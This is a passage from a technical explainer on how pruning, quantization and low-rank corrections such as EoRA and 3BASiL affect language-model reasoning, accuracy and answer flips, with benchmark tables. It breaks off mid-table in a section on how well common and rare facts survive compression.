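Instead, the model repeats itself. The researchers gave it the dense model's working up to a point just after the right answer appeared, then let it continue. They counted a paragraph as repetitive if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier paragraph. On AIME problems, the chance of moving from a new paragraph to a repetitive one was 2.6 percent in the dense model and 6.4 percent at 60 percent sparsity. The chance that another repetitive paragraph would follow rose from 2.9 to 32.7 percent. If that chance were constant, a loop would last only about one and a half paragraphs, so the 32.7 percent average probably combines many brief repetitions with a smaller number of answers in which the model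 never stops repeating itself.

Raising the token limit does not help much. With a limit of 65,536 tokens on AIME problems, pruned models finished 36 of 51 previously unfinished answers at 50 percent sparsity, but only two were correct. At 60 percent sparsity, they finished 10 of 68, and none were correct. This counts against the view that pruned models reason well but fail to stop. However, the problems were hard even for the dense model, which finished 20 more answers under the higher limit and got none of them right.

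On the easier MATH-500 problems, failure to stop explains more of the loss. At 60 percent sparsity, 41 percent of the unfinished answers had already stated the correct result, typically after about 2,100 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that counting such answers as correct would raise the model's accuracy from 70.2 to 75.2 percent. The dense model scored 85.1 percent, so this would recover about a third of the loss.

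They then tried to make the models finish their answers without retraining them. They had a pruned model continue the same text many times, and sorted the continuations into those that ended and those that ran to the limit. To push the model towards finishing, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations and added a multiple of it at one layer for every token, a technique called activation steering. On MATH-500 at 60 percent sparsity, this raised the share of finished answers from 78.2 to 88.5 percent and accuracy from 70.2 to 73.7 percent. Cutting off the working after 8,192 tokens and asking for an answer, a cruder method, reached 75.0 percent accuracy on this test, but steering did better on average over the three benchmarks.

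Some of the gain is luck, because a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed. Steering corrected 36 percent of the 7-billion-weight model's unfinished answers, while rerunning the models without steering corrected 17 percent, averaged over three model sizes. For answers that were finished but wrong, steering did no better than rerunning, correcting 31 percent compared with 32 percent. Steering therefore helps a model finish its answers but does not improve its reasoning.

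### How small errors compound

Errors can build up quickly in a long answer. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 13% |

A test with one-step answers would hardly distinguish these two models, while a task with 200 steps would separate them completely. For the same reason, a pruned model could look sound on multiple-choice questions and very weak on long problems.

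Some evidence fits this account. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) took 28 programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B had solved in every attempt. They narrowed the model's feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, by 30 percent. Accuracy fell to 65.0 percent on the half of the problems with shorter original answers and to 29.9 percent on the half with longer ones. The groups are small, and problems that need longer answers may be harder in other ways.

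Other results conflict with the formula's assumptions. Reasoning models often check their work and correct mistakes, which makes a long solution more reliable than pⁿ suggests. If wrong steps accumulated, wrong final answers should also become more common, but in the MATH-500 experiment the increase was mainly in unfinished answers. The formula fits those results better if the error at each step is getting permanently stuck in a loop, because a small chance of this in every paragraph becomes a large one over a long solution.

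Compounding also cannot explain a failure at the very first step, and this is what happens when pruning removes whole layers.

### Arithmetic that fails at the first token

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed seven of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing them by similarity, much as Gromov and colleagues did. They then gave the pruned model problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked both whether the right digit was its most probable next token and whether it reached the right answer when writing freely. They also tested the pruned model after finetuning it on the unpruned model's answers to general instructions.

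| Version | Right digit ranked first (%) | Written answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96 | 80 |
| Seven layers removed | 37 | 22 |
| Seven layers removed, then finetuned | 74 | 59 |

Accuracy fell by 59 points even when the model had to predict only one digit, which leaves no room for errors to build up. Every version made more errors when writing freely. After finetuning, the model's free-writing score was 80 percent of its one-digit score, close to the dense model's 83 percent, so nearly all of the remaining loss was already present in the first token.

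Like greedy decoding, this test counts a correct digit ranked second as a failure. Shrestha and colleagues do not report the correct digit's rank after they removed seven layers, so the arithmetic may be weakened rather than erased. The result does rule out that the model calculates normally and makes mistakes only in long answers. A similar test of syntax gave a similar result. The dense model supplied the missing closing bracket in 85 percent of short Python expressions and the pruned model in 40 percent, which finetuning raised only to 49.5 percent.

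Arithmetic explains only part of the pruned model's additional failures on word problems. Most came from faulty reasoning, although calculation errors grew by a larger factor. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the dense model and 100 from the pruned and finetuned one. Faulty logic accounted for 67 of the dense model's errors and 66 of the pruned model's, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. But the pruned model failed about 71 percent of all problems and the dense model about 11 percent, so per 100 problems, logic errors rose from about 7 to 47 and pure calculation errors from about 1.5 to 16.

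### What retraining restores

To give retraining the best chance, Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on the same kind of problem they would be tested on. Each dense model generated eight answers to every problem in GSM8K's training set. Its pruned version then trained on about 54,000 of these answers, and the training could update all its remaining weights.

| Model | Dense (%) | Layers removed (%) | Best score after finetuning (%) |
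|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

Finetuning restored much of the score for Llama and Qwen but left both more than 20 points below their scores before pruning. These results use the highest test score reached during training, so they slightly overstate the recovery. Mistral-7B did worse, reaching 11.3 percent compared with 46.1 percent before pruning, but only 43 percent of its training answers were correct. The training answers for Llama and Qwen were 86 and 94 percent correct, so wrong answers cannot explain most of their shortfall.

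It is hard to say how much of Llama's recovery from 0.9 to 51.5 percent was an old ability coming back, because tens of thousands of worked solutions could also have retaught it school mathematics from scratch. For a developer, it matters more whether the recovery extends to other tasks, and the results there are poor. When the researchers trained the pruned Qwen model on a million answers to general instructions, about ten times their usual amount, its retention on GSM8K rose from 33 to 54 percent. But its retention on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 40 to 26 percent, and its average over four written tests rose only from 47 to 48 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised GSM8K retention from 33 to 42 percent.

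*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) also reports that removing even a few layers caused severe failures on long reasoning while scores on knowledge tests stayed stable, and that a small amount of finetuning recovered little of the lost reasoning ability.

Much more training might recover more of the lost ability. Minitron-Depth, the student with half of its teacher's layers, is a partial test of this because its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Shrestha and colleagues finetuned the released model to follow instructions and found that it solved 23.9 percent of GSM8K, 49 percent of the dense model's score. It kept 34 percent of the dense model's score on MBPP+ and still failed at simple arithmetic.

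This case is suggestive at best. Minitron had twice the share of its layers removed as the other models did, and its developers chose the layers and the training data differently. The public version also lacks the later stages of training, which included finetuning on mathematics and code, and after which the developers reported much stronger results. Minitron shows that extensive general training does not automatically restore reasoning, but not whether general training followed by specialised training could.

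Retraining is more effective when pruning has removed scattered weights. Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with a light form of finetuning that keeps the pruned weights at zero. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model at 60 percent sparsity.

| Version | MATH-500 (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| Pruned | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Pruned, with steering | 73.7 | 19.5 |
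| Pruned, then finetuned | 74.8 | 33.4 |

Finetuning was hardly better than steering on mathematics, where many failures happened because the model didn't stop generating. On programming, where the model also often wrote wrong programs, finetuning recovered about four times as much as steering. The finetuning used solutions written by a larger dense model, so some of the gain may be new learning rather than recovered ability.

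In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and feed-forward channels from Llama models and found that instruction following collapsed first. At 30 percent sparsity, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had fallen from 74 to 41 percent. They argue that much of the apparent loss in other abilities is a failure to respond coherently, and that developers should therefore retrain on general instructions, even to restore mathematics. Instruction data gave the best recovery in their tests, but the average gain was only one point. If the other abilities had been largely intact, retraining would probably have improved scores more, although it was brief.

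### Which repair suits which kind of pruning

If pruning only makes right answers rarer, repeated attempts should eventually find them. A model that solves a problem 13 percent of the time has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Song and Zheng tested this by giving models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem. They call the share of problems a model solves at least once its coverage. The next table shows how much of the dense model's coverage remained after they removed half of one kind of component without retraining.

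| Half removed | Qwen3.6-35B (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 101 | 100 |
| Feed-forward width | 48 | 19 |
| Layers | 9 | 5 |

With half their experts removed, the two models kept 93 and 76 percent of their single-attempt accuracy and all of their coverage, meaning they could still solve as many problems, but less often. After the other two kinds of pruning, hundreds of attempts could not make up the loss. With 30 percent of its layers removed, Qwen3.6-35B solved only 5.6 percent of AIME problems in 512 attempts. With 60 percent removed, it solved none, and its answers were much shorter, so it was finishing with wrong answers rather than running out of tokens.

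The comparison favours expert pruning in one respect, because removing experts leaves the computation for each token almost unchanged, whereas narrowing or deleting layers reduces it. Coverage can also overstate ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model could guess some correctly over thousands of attempts. The result does not hold for every model, since Gemma-4-26B lost coverage at milder levels of expert pruning.

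Repeated attempts also use more tokens. Qwen3.6-35B with half its experts removed needed 22 attempts to reach 90 percent of the dense model's coverage on AIME, compared with 20 for the dense model. With 80 percent removed, it needed 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens, which would defeat the purpose of compressing it. The method is also useful only if something can check the answers, such as a set of tests for a program, and a customer who asks a factual question has no such check.

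When pruning removes scattered weights, up to about half of the total, a developer can reasonably start with repairs that don't require retraining. These are adding a solved example to the prompt for short answers and limiting the length of the working for reasoning. At 60 percent, these repairs still help with mathematics, but programming needs retraining. After moderate expert pruning, giving the model several attempts can make up for lower accuracy wherever there is a reliable way to check the answers.

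Once pruning has removed a large share of the layers, no repair that takes little compute helps much, and retraining recovers only part of the lost ability. Removing fewer layers is safer. After Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from Qwen2.5-7B and finetuned it, the model kept between 80 and 90 percent of its average score on four written tests, depending on which layers they removed. With seven layers removed, it kept between 26 and 52 percent and ran about 30 percent faster.

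## What can a low-rank correction restore?

A low-rank correction adds a small extra path beside each compressed layer to restore part of what the layer lost. Unlike retraining, it does not change the weights that survive compression. In tests on a pruned Llama-3-8B, small corrections fitted to text from a task regained between about a fifth and a third of the accuracy that pruning had removed on that task, and corrections four times as large regained more than half.

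### The compression error and its size

The compression error is the difference between a layer's dense weights W and its compressed weights Ŵ:

ΔW = W − Ŵ

Adding ΔW back would restore the layer exactly, but ΔW has as many entries as W, so storing it would undo the compression. A low-rank correction instead stores two smaller tables, a tall, thin B and a short, wide A, whose product BA approximates ΔW. For an input x, the corrected layer outputs Ŵx + BAx.

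The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. A rank-1 table is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so all its rows repeat the same pattern at different strengths. A rank-128 table is the sum of 128 such tables. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-128 correction has 2 × 4,096 × 128 entries, or about 1.05 million, which is 6.25 percent of the layer's 16.8 million weights. But if the compressed layer uses 4 bits per weight and the correction uses 16, the correction takes up a quarter as much memory as the layer.

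The standard way to find B and A is singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of rank-1 patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, and the matching u is the direction in the output that it affects. The singular value σ measures the strength of that effect, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first r terms gives the rank-r table closest to ΔW, leaving a squared difference equal to the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. A small correction therefore works well only if a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

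### Weighting the error by what a task uses

The correction BA should minimise the reconstruction error, ‖(ΔW − BA)X‖², where X again holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. Plain decomposition ignores which inputs are active, so it minimises a different quantity.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Compression has left an error of 0.8 on the weight from the first input to the first output, and 0.5 on the weight from the second input to the second output, so ΔW = diag(0.8, 0.5). The text for task A has two tokens. One activates only the first input, with size 1, and the other activates only the second, with size 3. Task B's text also has two tokens, but the sizes are 3 and 1. The best rank-1 correction repairs one of the two weights and leaves the other unchanged.

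| Correction | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 6.01 |
| Plain (repairs the 0.8) | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted for task A (repairs the 0.5) | 0.64 | 5.76 |

The weighted correction is much better on task A and much worse on task B. If the calibration text contained equal amounts of both tasks, the two inputs would count equally and the weighted method would also repair the 0.8.

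Liu, Khadkevich and colleagues (2024), in *EoRA*, turned this weighting into a method that needs no training. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and split XXᵀ into QΛQᵀ. The columns of Q are directions in the layer's input, and Λ lists how strongly the text activates each one.
2. Multiply ΔW by Q√Λ, which stretches the error along heavily used directions. In the example, diag(0.8, 0.5) becomes diag(0.8, 1.5).
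3. Decompose the stretched error and keep the r largest terms. At rank 1, this keeps the 1.5.
4. Undo the stretching by multiplying by the inverse of Q√Λ. In the example, 1.5 / 3 gives back the missing 0.5.

The stretched error is the same size as the output error on the calibration text, so truncating it in step 3 gives the best correction of the chosen rank for that text. The last step divides by the entries of √Λ, so it fails if the text never activates some direction, because the entry for that direction is zero. Later methods avoid this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ.

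The result simplifies to BA = UUᵀΔW, where the columns of U are r directions in the layer's output. The correction removes the error along these r directions for every input, and the calibration text only determines which directions they are. For a given input, the correction therefore can't increase a layer's squared error, even on text unlike the calibration sample. In the example, the correction for task A still lowers the error on task B slightly, from 6.01 to 5.76. SparseGPT's adjustments to the surviving weights don't have this guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to each layer separately, and later layers can combine the remaining errors in ways that make a final answer worse.

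### What the correction restored

Liu and colleagues pruned Llama-3-8B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT and added rank-128 corrections to its layers. They built a separate correction for each test, using 32 passages from that test's training set and 32 passages of web text. The table compares EoRA with two other methods that need no training and with ApiQ, which trains B and A to reduce the same output error.

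| Version | ARC-Challenge | MathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.4 | 40.1 | 36.2 |
| Pruned, no correction | 30.1 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Plain decomposition | 32.0 | 26.5 | 3.0 |
| Weighted by each input's average size | 31.7 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| ApiQ (trained) | 34.2 | 28.8 | 14.6 |
| EoRA | 34.6 | 29.9 | 14.0 |

EoRA recovered 35 percent of the score lost to compression on GSM8K, 25 percent on MathQA and 22 percent on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, the corrected model still scored only 39 percent as high as the dense model. EoRA took 15 minutes and ApiQ took two and a half hours. ApiQ's lead on GSM8K is too small to mean much here, but it also led by more than a point on both LLaMA-2 models tested.

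Perplexity is again a poor guide to the differences. On Wikipedia text, plain decomposition lowered the pruned model's perplexity from 12.32 to 11.31, and EoRA lowered it to 11.07, yet EoRA's GSM8K score was more than four times that of plain decomposition.

Corrections also help quantized models, and they help most where quantization does the most damage. Each cell below shows the score before and after a rank-128 EoRA correction.

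| Compression | ARC-Challenge | MathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 45.9 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 37.2 | 27.7 → 30.7 |
| 3 bits | 20.9 → 31.7 | 22.4 → 29.1 | 0.5 → 11.9 |
| 2:4 pattern and 4 bits | 18.3 → 31.2 | 19.9 → 29.6 | 0.0 → 10.2 |

Some of the ARC-Challenge gain in the last two rows only brings the model back to the 25 percent expected from guessing. At 4 bits, the weighting hardly matters, since plain decomposition reached 31.2 percent on GSM8K.

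### Is the correction worth its memory and time?

A higher-rank correction restores more. On the 2:4 model, GSM8K rose from 10.8 percent at rank 64 to 14.0 at rank 128, 17.1 at rank 256 and 23.3 at rank 512. The correction also tolerates quantization. A rank-512 correction stored at 4 bits takes the same memory as a rank-128 correction at 16 bits, but it raised ARC-Challenge to 41.5 percent, compared with 34.6 for the rank-128 correction.

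The next table shows the size of the whole model with and without a rank-512 correction stored at 4 bits.

| Version | Size (GB) | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.08 | 50.4 | 40.1 |
| 3 bits | 4.63 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| 3 bits, corrected | 5.28 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4 bits | 5.35 | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| 4 bits, corrected | 6.01 | 48.8 | 38.9 |
| 2:4 pattern | 9.12 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| 2:4 pattern, corrected | 9.77 | 41.5 | 33.6 |

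A developer short of memory would do better to use a plain 4-bit model than a corrected 3-bit one. The two are almost the same size, and the 4-bit model scores higher on both tests. The corrected 2:4 model is nearly twice as large as the plain 4-bit model and still scores lower, so the only reason to choose it would be speed. The correction looks most useful when applied to 4-bit weights, where it adds 0.66 gigabytes and brings both scores within two points of the dense model's.

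Low-rank corrections slow a model more than their size suggests. They need few multiplications, but the chip has to move the layer's inputs and outputs through memory a second time. Liu and colleagues measured this on Llama-3-70B generating text for a single user. The dense model took 60 milliseconds per token and the 3-bit model took 35. Adding a rank-128 correction with ordinary software raised the 3-bit model's time to 54 milliseconds, and custom code that merges part of the correction with the main calculation reduced it to 43. At 4 bits with ordinary software, the corrected model was slower than the dense model, at 61 milliseconds per token.

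### Recovery or adaptation?

The calibration text came from the tests' own training sets, so the gains could reflect adaptation to each test as well as recovery of what compression removed. But EoRA is fitted only to reproduce the dense layer's output, and at full rank it would restore the dense model, so it cannot teach the model new answers as finetuning can. The GSM8K gain is therefore best described as recovery that prioritizes what the model needs for GSM8K.

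Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, finetunes a model by freezing the main weights and training only B and A on examples of the task. Liu and colleagues did this with the tests' training sets, starting B and A either from the usual initial values or from EoRA's correction.

| Version | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.4 | 40.1 |
| Dense, finetuned | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| 2:4 pattern, EoRA only | 34.6 | 29.9 |
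| 2:4 pattern, finetuned from the usual start | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| 2:4 pattern, finetuned from EoRA | 48.5 | 54.7 |

After finetuning, the pruned model beat the original dense model on MathQA by almost 15 points. Recovery alone cannot explain this gain, because the original model did not have the ability. The finetuned dense model is the fairer baseline. The pruned model had caught up with it on MathQA but was still 8 points behind on ARC-Challenge. A developer who compares a corrected and finetuned model only with the original could easily conclude that compression had done no harm.

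It is harder to say how much of EoRA's own gain depends on task text. A method that weights each input by its average size uses the same text but gained only 1.1 points on GSM8K, compared with EoRA's 11.8. Access to the text is therefore not enough to produce the larger gain, and the method also has to account for how the inputs vary together.

Results on ARC-Challenge allow a rough comparison between using general text alone and adding ARC questions. In *3BASiL*, Makni, Meng and Mazumder (2026) applied EoRA at rank 64 to the same model and pruning pattern as Liu and colleagues, but used only web text. The score rose from 32.6 to 34.6 percent. Liu and colleagues used a mixture of ARC questions and web text at the same rank, and their score rose from 30.1 to 33.1 percent. The two teams' scores are not directly comparable, since their dense models scored 53.3 and 50.4 percent respectively.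 But the gains differ by only one point, which is within the noise, so general text may provide much of the benefit on this test.

GSM8K had the largest gain and lacks this control. Another useful test would be to prune the model with SparseGPT using GSM8K text for calibration, since the choice of calibration text can change written mathematics scores considerably. Without that result, one cannot tell how much of the gain requires a correction.

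Liu and colleagues also don't report how the correction for one test affects results on the others. Their intended use partly avoids this problem, because a company would keep one compressed model in memory and switch between small corrections, each made for a particular task. This suits a product with a few known functions, but a general assistant would need a way to choose the right correction for each request.

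### Choosing the sparse and low-rank parts together

EoRA corrects a layer after pruning. Another approach is to choose the surviving weights and the low-rank part together, so that neither uses capacity on what the other can represent.

Suppose a four-by-four table has 3 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and its compressed version can use two non-zero weights per row plus a rank-1 correction. Pruning first keeps the 3 and one of the 1s in each row. The eight discarded 1s then form a pattern that differs from row to row, which no rank-1 table can match exactly. Choosing the two parts together reproduces the original table exactly, because the low-rank part can hold a 1 in every position while the sparse part adds 2 on the diagonal.

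*HASSLE-free* (Makni, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) searches for such a split by alternating between two steps. The first subtracts the current low-rank part from the dense weights and prunes the remainder with SparseGPT. The second subtracts the resulting sparse part from the dense weights and fits a new low-rank part to the remainder. The method repeats both steps 80 times, whereas EoRA amounts to a single round.

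The HASSLE-free paper compares its method with OATS, which alternates in a similar way but, like Wanda, ignores correlations between inputs. With the 2:4 pattern and rank 64, Llama-3-8B averaged 58.1 percent on eight multiple-choice tests with OATS and 59.9 percent with HASSLE-free. The gain was 3.2 points on ARC-Easy and 1.0 on ARC-Challenge.

The 3BASiL method changes both parts more gradually. It keeps two copies of the sparse part, one that may use every weight and one that must follow the sparsity pattern. Each round updates the free copy, refits the low-rank part and prunes the restricted copy. A penalty for differences between the copies grows until they match. This lets a weight move in or out of the sparse part while the low-rank part adjusts. 3BASiL is also over seven times faster than a version of HASSLE-free that took almost 16 hours on Llama-3-8B.

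The table below gives results for Llama-3-8B with the 2:4 pattern, rank 64 and web text for calibration. The last column shows 3BASiL's retention corrected for guessing.

| Test | Dense | EoRA | HASSLE-free | 3BASiL | Above-chance score kept by 3BASiL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 81.4 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 90 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 72.9 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 89 |
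| PIQA | 80.8 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 86 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 57.7 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 80 |
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 79 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 69.7 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 64.3 | 72 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 45.0 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.3 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 53 |

Choosing the parts together helped on nearly every test, but the recovery was uneven. The model kept about 90 percent of its above-chance score on BoolQ and WinoGrande, but only about half on ARC-Challenge. The large gain on RTE is less certain because that test has fewer than 300 questions. None of the eight tests requires a written answer, so these results don't show whether the joint methods would improve on EoRA's 14 percent on GSM8K.

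SLiM, a method in Mozaffari's thesis, quantizes the weights, prunes them and then calculates a low-rank correction for the damage from both. Mozaffari reports accuracy gains of up to 5.66 percent over earlier methods. SLiM's compressed models also beat uncompressed models with the same number of parameters by 0.6 percent. These are average scores, so we can't tell from them whether weak tasks recovered as much as strong ones.

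### Repairs that overlap

A low-rank correction has less to restore if the compression was done carefully. In *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026) tested this on models they had shrunk by 40 percent using low-rank factorisation instead of pruning.

Odema and colleagues first fixed a flaw in the calibration. Many factorisation methods record each layer's inputs from the dense model, but in use a layer receives inputs that the compressed layers before it have distorted. In one 3-billion-weight model, the squared difference between the dense and compressed activations grew from about 1 percent of their squared size at the fifth layer to 27 percent at the last. They therefore compressed one layer at a time and ran the calibration text through each compressed layer to get the inputs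 for the next. Then they added an EoRA correction and measured how much it raised the average score on five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Gain from EoRA, ordinary calibration | Gain from EoRA, improved calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 0.47 |

With the improved calibration, EoRA added an average of 0.32 points instead of 0.63. Odema and colleagues conclude that the two methods target related errors, so combining them gives less than the sum of their separate benefits. But the differences are small, and in the two smallest models the average score varied by about half a point across different calibration samples. The researchers also applied only a tenth of the calculated correction, because the full amount overcorrected.

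The 3BASiL experiments provide stronger evidence of overlap. After compressing a block of layers, Makni and colleagues briefly trained its remaining weights to make the whole block's output match the dense block's on the same 128 calibration passages. This step, which they call transformer matching, works with or without a low-rank part. The next table shows both options for Llama-3-8B in the 2:4 pattern, using SparseGPT for pruning and HASSLE-free for the rank-64 part.

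| Version | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned only | 71.2 | 56.5 | 32.6 |
| With low-rank part | 74.8 | 66.2 | 38.6 |
| With matching | 76.3 | 65.3 | 40.4 |
| With both | 76.9 | 67.2 | 41.8 |
| Dense | 80.8 | 77.7 | 53.3 |

By itself, the low-rank part added 9.7 points on ARC-Easy and 6.0 on ARC-Challenge. After matching, it added only 1.9 and 1.5. Properly adjusting the surviving weights could therefore restore most of what the small correction restored. Matching adds no parameters to the model and doesn't slow it down, so a developer who can run a short training step should try it before adding a correction.

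A larger low-rank part can still be worthwhile if it replaces some of the sparse weights. Makni and colleagues compared two models that each stored half as many numbers as the original. The first stored only sparse weights, in the 2:4 pattern. The second kept two of every eight weights and used the remaining storage for a low-rank part, which would have a rank of about 512 in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. With matching, the first scored 65.3 percent on ARC-Easy and 40.4 on ARC-Challenge, while the second scored 73.4 and 44.5. Part of the difference comes from the compression method, since the first model used SparseGPT and the second used 3BASiL.

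### Apple's trained adapters

Apple already uses low-rank corrections in a consumer product. Apple (2025) describes two language models behind Apple Intelligence: one with about 3 billion weights that runs on the user's device, and a larger mixture-of-experts model that runs on Apple's servers. Apple compressed both and added low-rank corrections, which it calls Quality Recovery Adapters.

Apple used quantization-aware training to compress its on-device model's weights to 2 bits each. It found that training was smoother with the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, times a scale, than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. Apple then froze the compressed weights and trained low-rank adapters in each layer on the same data mixture as the base model. Because that data is broad, the adapters are a general repair, unlike EoRA's corrections, which are for single tasks and can be calculated without a training run.

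For the server model, Apple builds the initial correction before compressing the weights. It decomposes the weights themselves, moves the strongest singular directions into the adapter and compresses only the remainder. For example, if a table has the rows 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.9, its strongest direction is a table with 0.85 in every position. Subtracting that leaves only entries of 0.05 and −0.05. The largest number to compress falls from 0.9 to 0.05, so the same number of bits gives a grid 18 times finer. Real layers are less repetitive, so they gain less. Apple then trains these adapters too.

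Apple stores the remainder in a format designed for images in games and other graphics, so its graphics chips can already unpack it in hardware. The format packs each block of 36 weights into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight. Apple also stores a 16-bit offset for each block, which brings the total to 4 bits per weight.

Apple's account of the adapters gives no scores for the models before compression or without the adapters, so it doesn't show how much quality the adapters recover, or whether they help all 16 supported languages equally. Apple recommends the smaller model to app developers for work such as summarising, extracting information and refining text, and states that it is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge.

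## What can change while the average score holds?

A compressed model can keep its accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Suppose that before compression, a model answers 70 of 100 users correctly. After compression, 8 of the right answers become wrong and 8 of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70 percent, but the result has changed for 16 users. The average score on a test of social bias can also stay the same while results get worse for some groups of people and better for others.

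### Answers that flip

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues define a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In their main comparison of six ways of quantizing a model on seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by another 43 percent.

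Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers deleted more layers from Llama-2-13B, its MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, but the number of flips grew almost in proportion to the number of layers deleted.

Gains keep up with losses partly because wrong answers usually have smaller margins than right ones, so they change more often. When a 4-bit method compressed Llama-2-70B, 5.0 percent of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. If a wrong answer to a four-option question changed at random, it would have one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues found that changed answers land on the right option more often than that, since the remaining options are not equally likely. If such a model started with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, it would lose 3 right answers and change about 5.3 wrong ones. If half of those became right, it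 would gain about 2.6, for a net loss of less than half a point.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. It stays the same if compression raises the log-probabilities of some correct tokens by as much as it lowers those of others.

A flip shows that a model's behaviour has changed, but not that the model has become less useful. To test usefulness, Dutta and colleagues gave the models 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 before quantization, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. When asked to start every sentence with the letter A, a 4-bit version capitalised the second word of each sentence instead. But one 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B scored 6.81, above the original's 6.52, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. The larger model's six lower scores could also be partly noise, because they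 are all compared with a single score for the original.

### How many tokens change?

Counting flips on a test requires questions with known answers. A developer can also run ordinary text through the original and compressed models and count how often their most probable next tokens differ. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) did this for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and examined which measure of distance between original and copy best predicts the count.

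Write p for the dense model's probability for a token and q for the compressed model's. Reports on compression usually give the first of these two measures, averaged over the text:

KL divergence = Σ p · log(p / q)

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation approximately equals the share of tokens that change. The median ratio of that share to total variation was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3 percent of the tokens change.

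KL divergence has no such simple interpretation, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Suppose that every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01. But the number of changed tokens depends roughly on the square root of each token's divergence, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so the first could have ten times as many changed tokens. When Felicio compared compressed models across different base models and texts, the model with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the model with the lower total variation.

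The rule worked less well on code, where two of three newly tested models changed fewer tokens than expected from total variation. It also doesn't account for how much each change matters, so replacing a word with a synonym counts as much as replacing a digit in a sum. For a given model and text, pruned and quantized copies with the same KL divergence changed nearly the same number of tokens, even though they may lose very different abilities.

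### Common facts can lose a larger share than rare ones

Wu and colleagues looked for uneven changes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compressed these models with 11 methods at several strengths, which gave 105 combinations of model and setting. Their main test of knowledge, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions that the models must answer from memory. They split the questions into equal groups of common, middling and rare facts, based on how often people view the Wikipedia page for each question's subject.

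On PopQA, rare facts had higher retention than the test as a whole in 104 of the 105 combinations, and common facts had lower retention in 92. In contrast, rare facts disappeared first when Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions from a model. The next table shows the difference from overall PopQA retention, in percentage points.

| Compression | Rare facts | Common facts |
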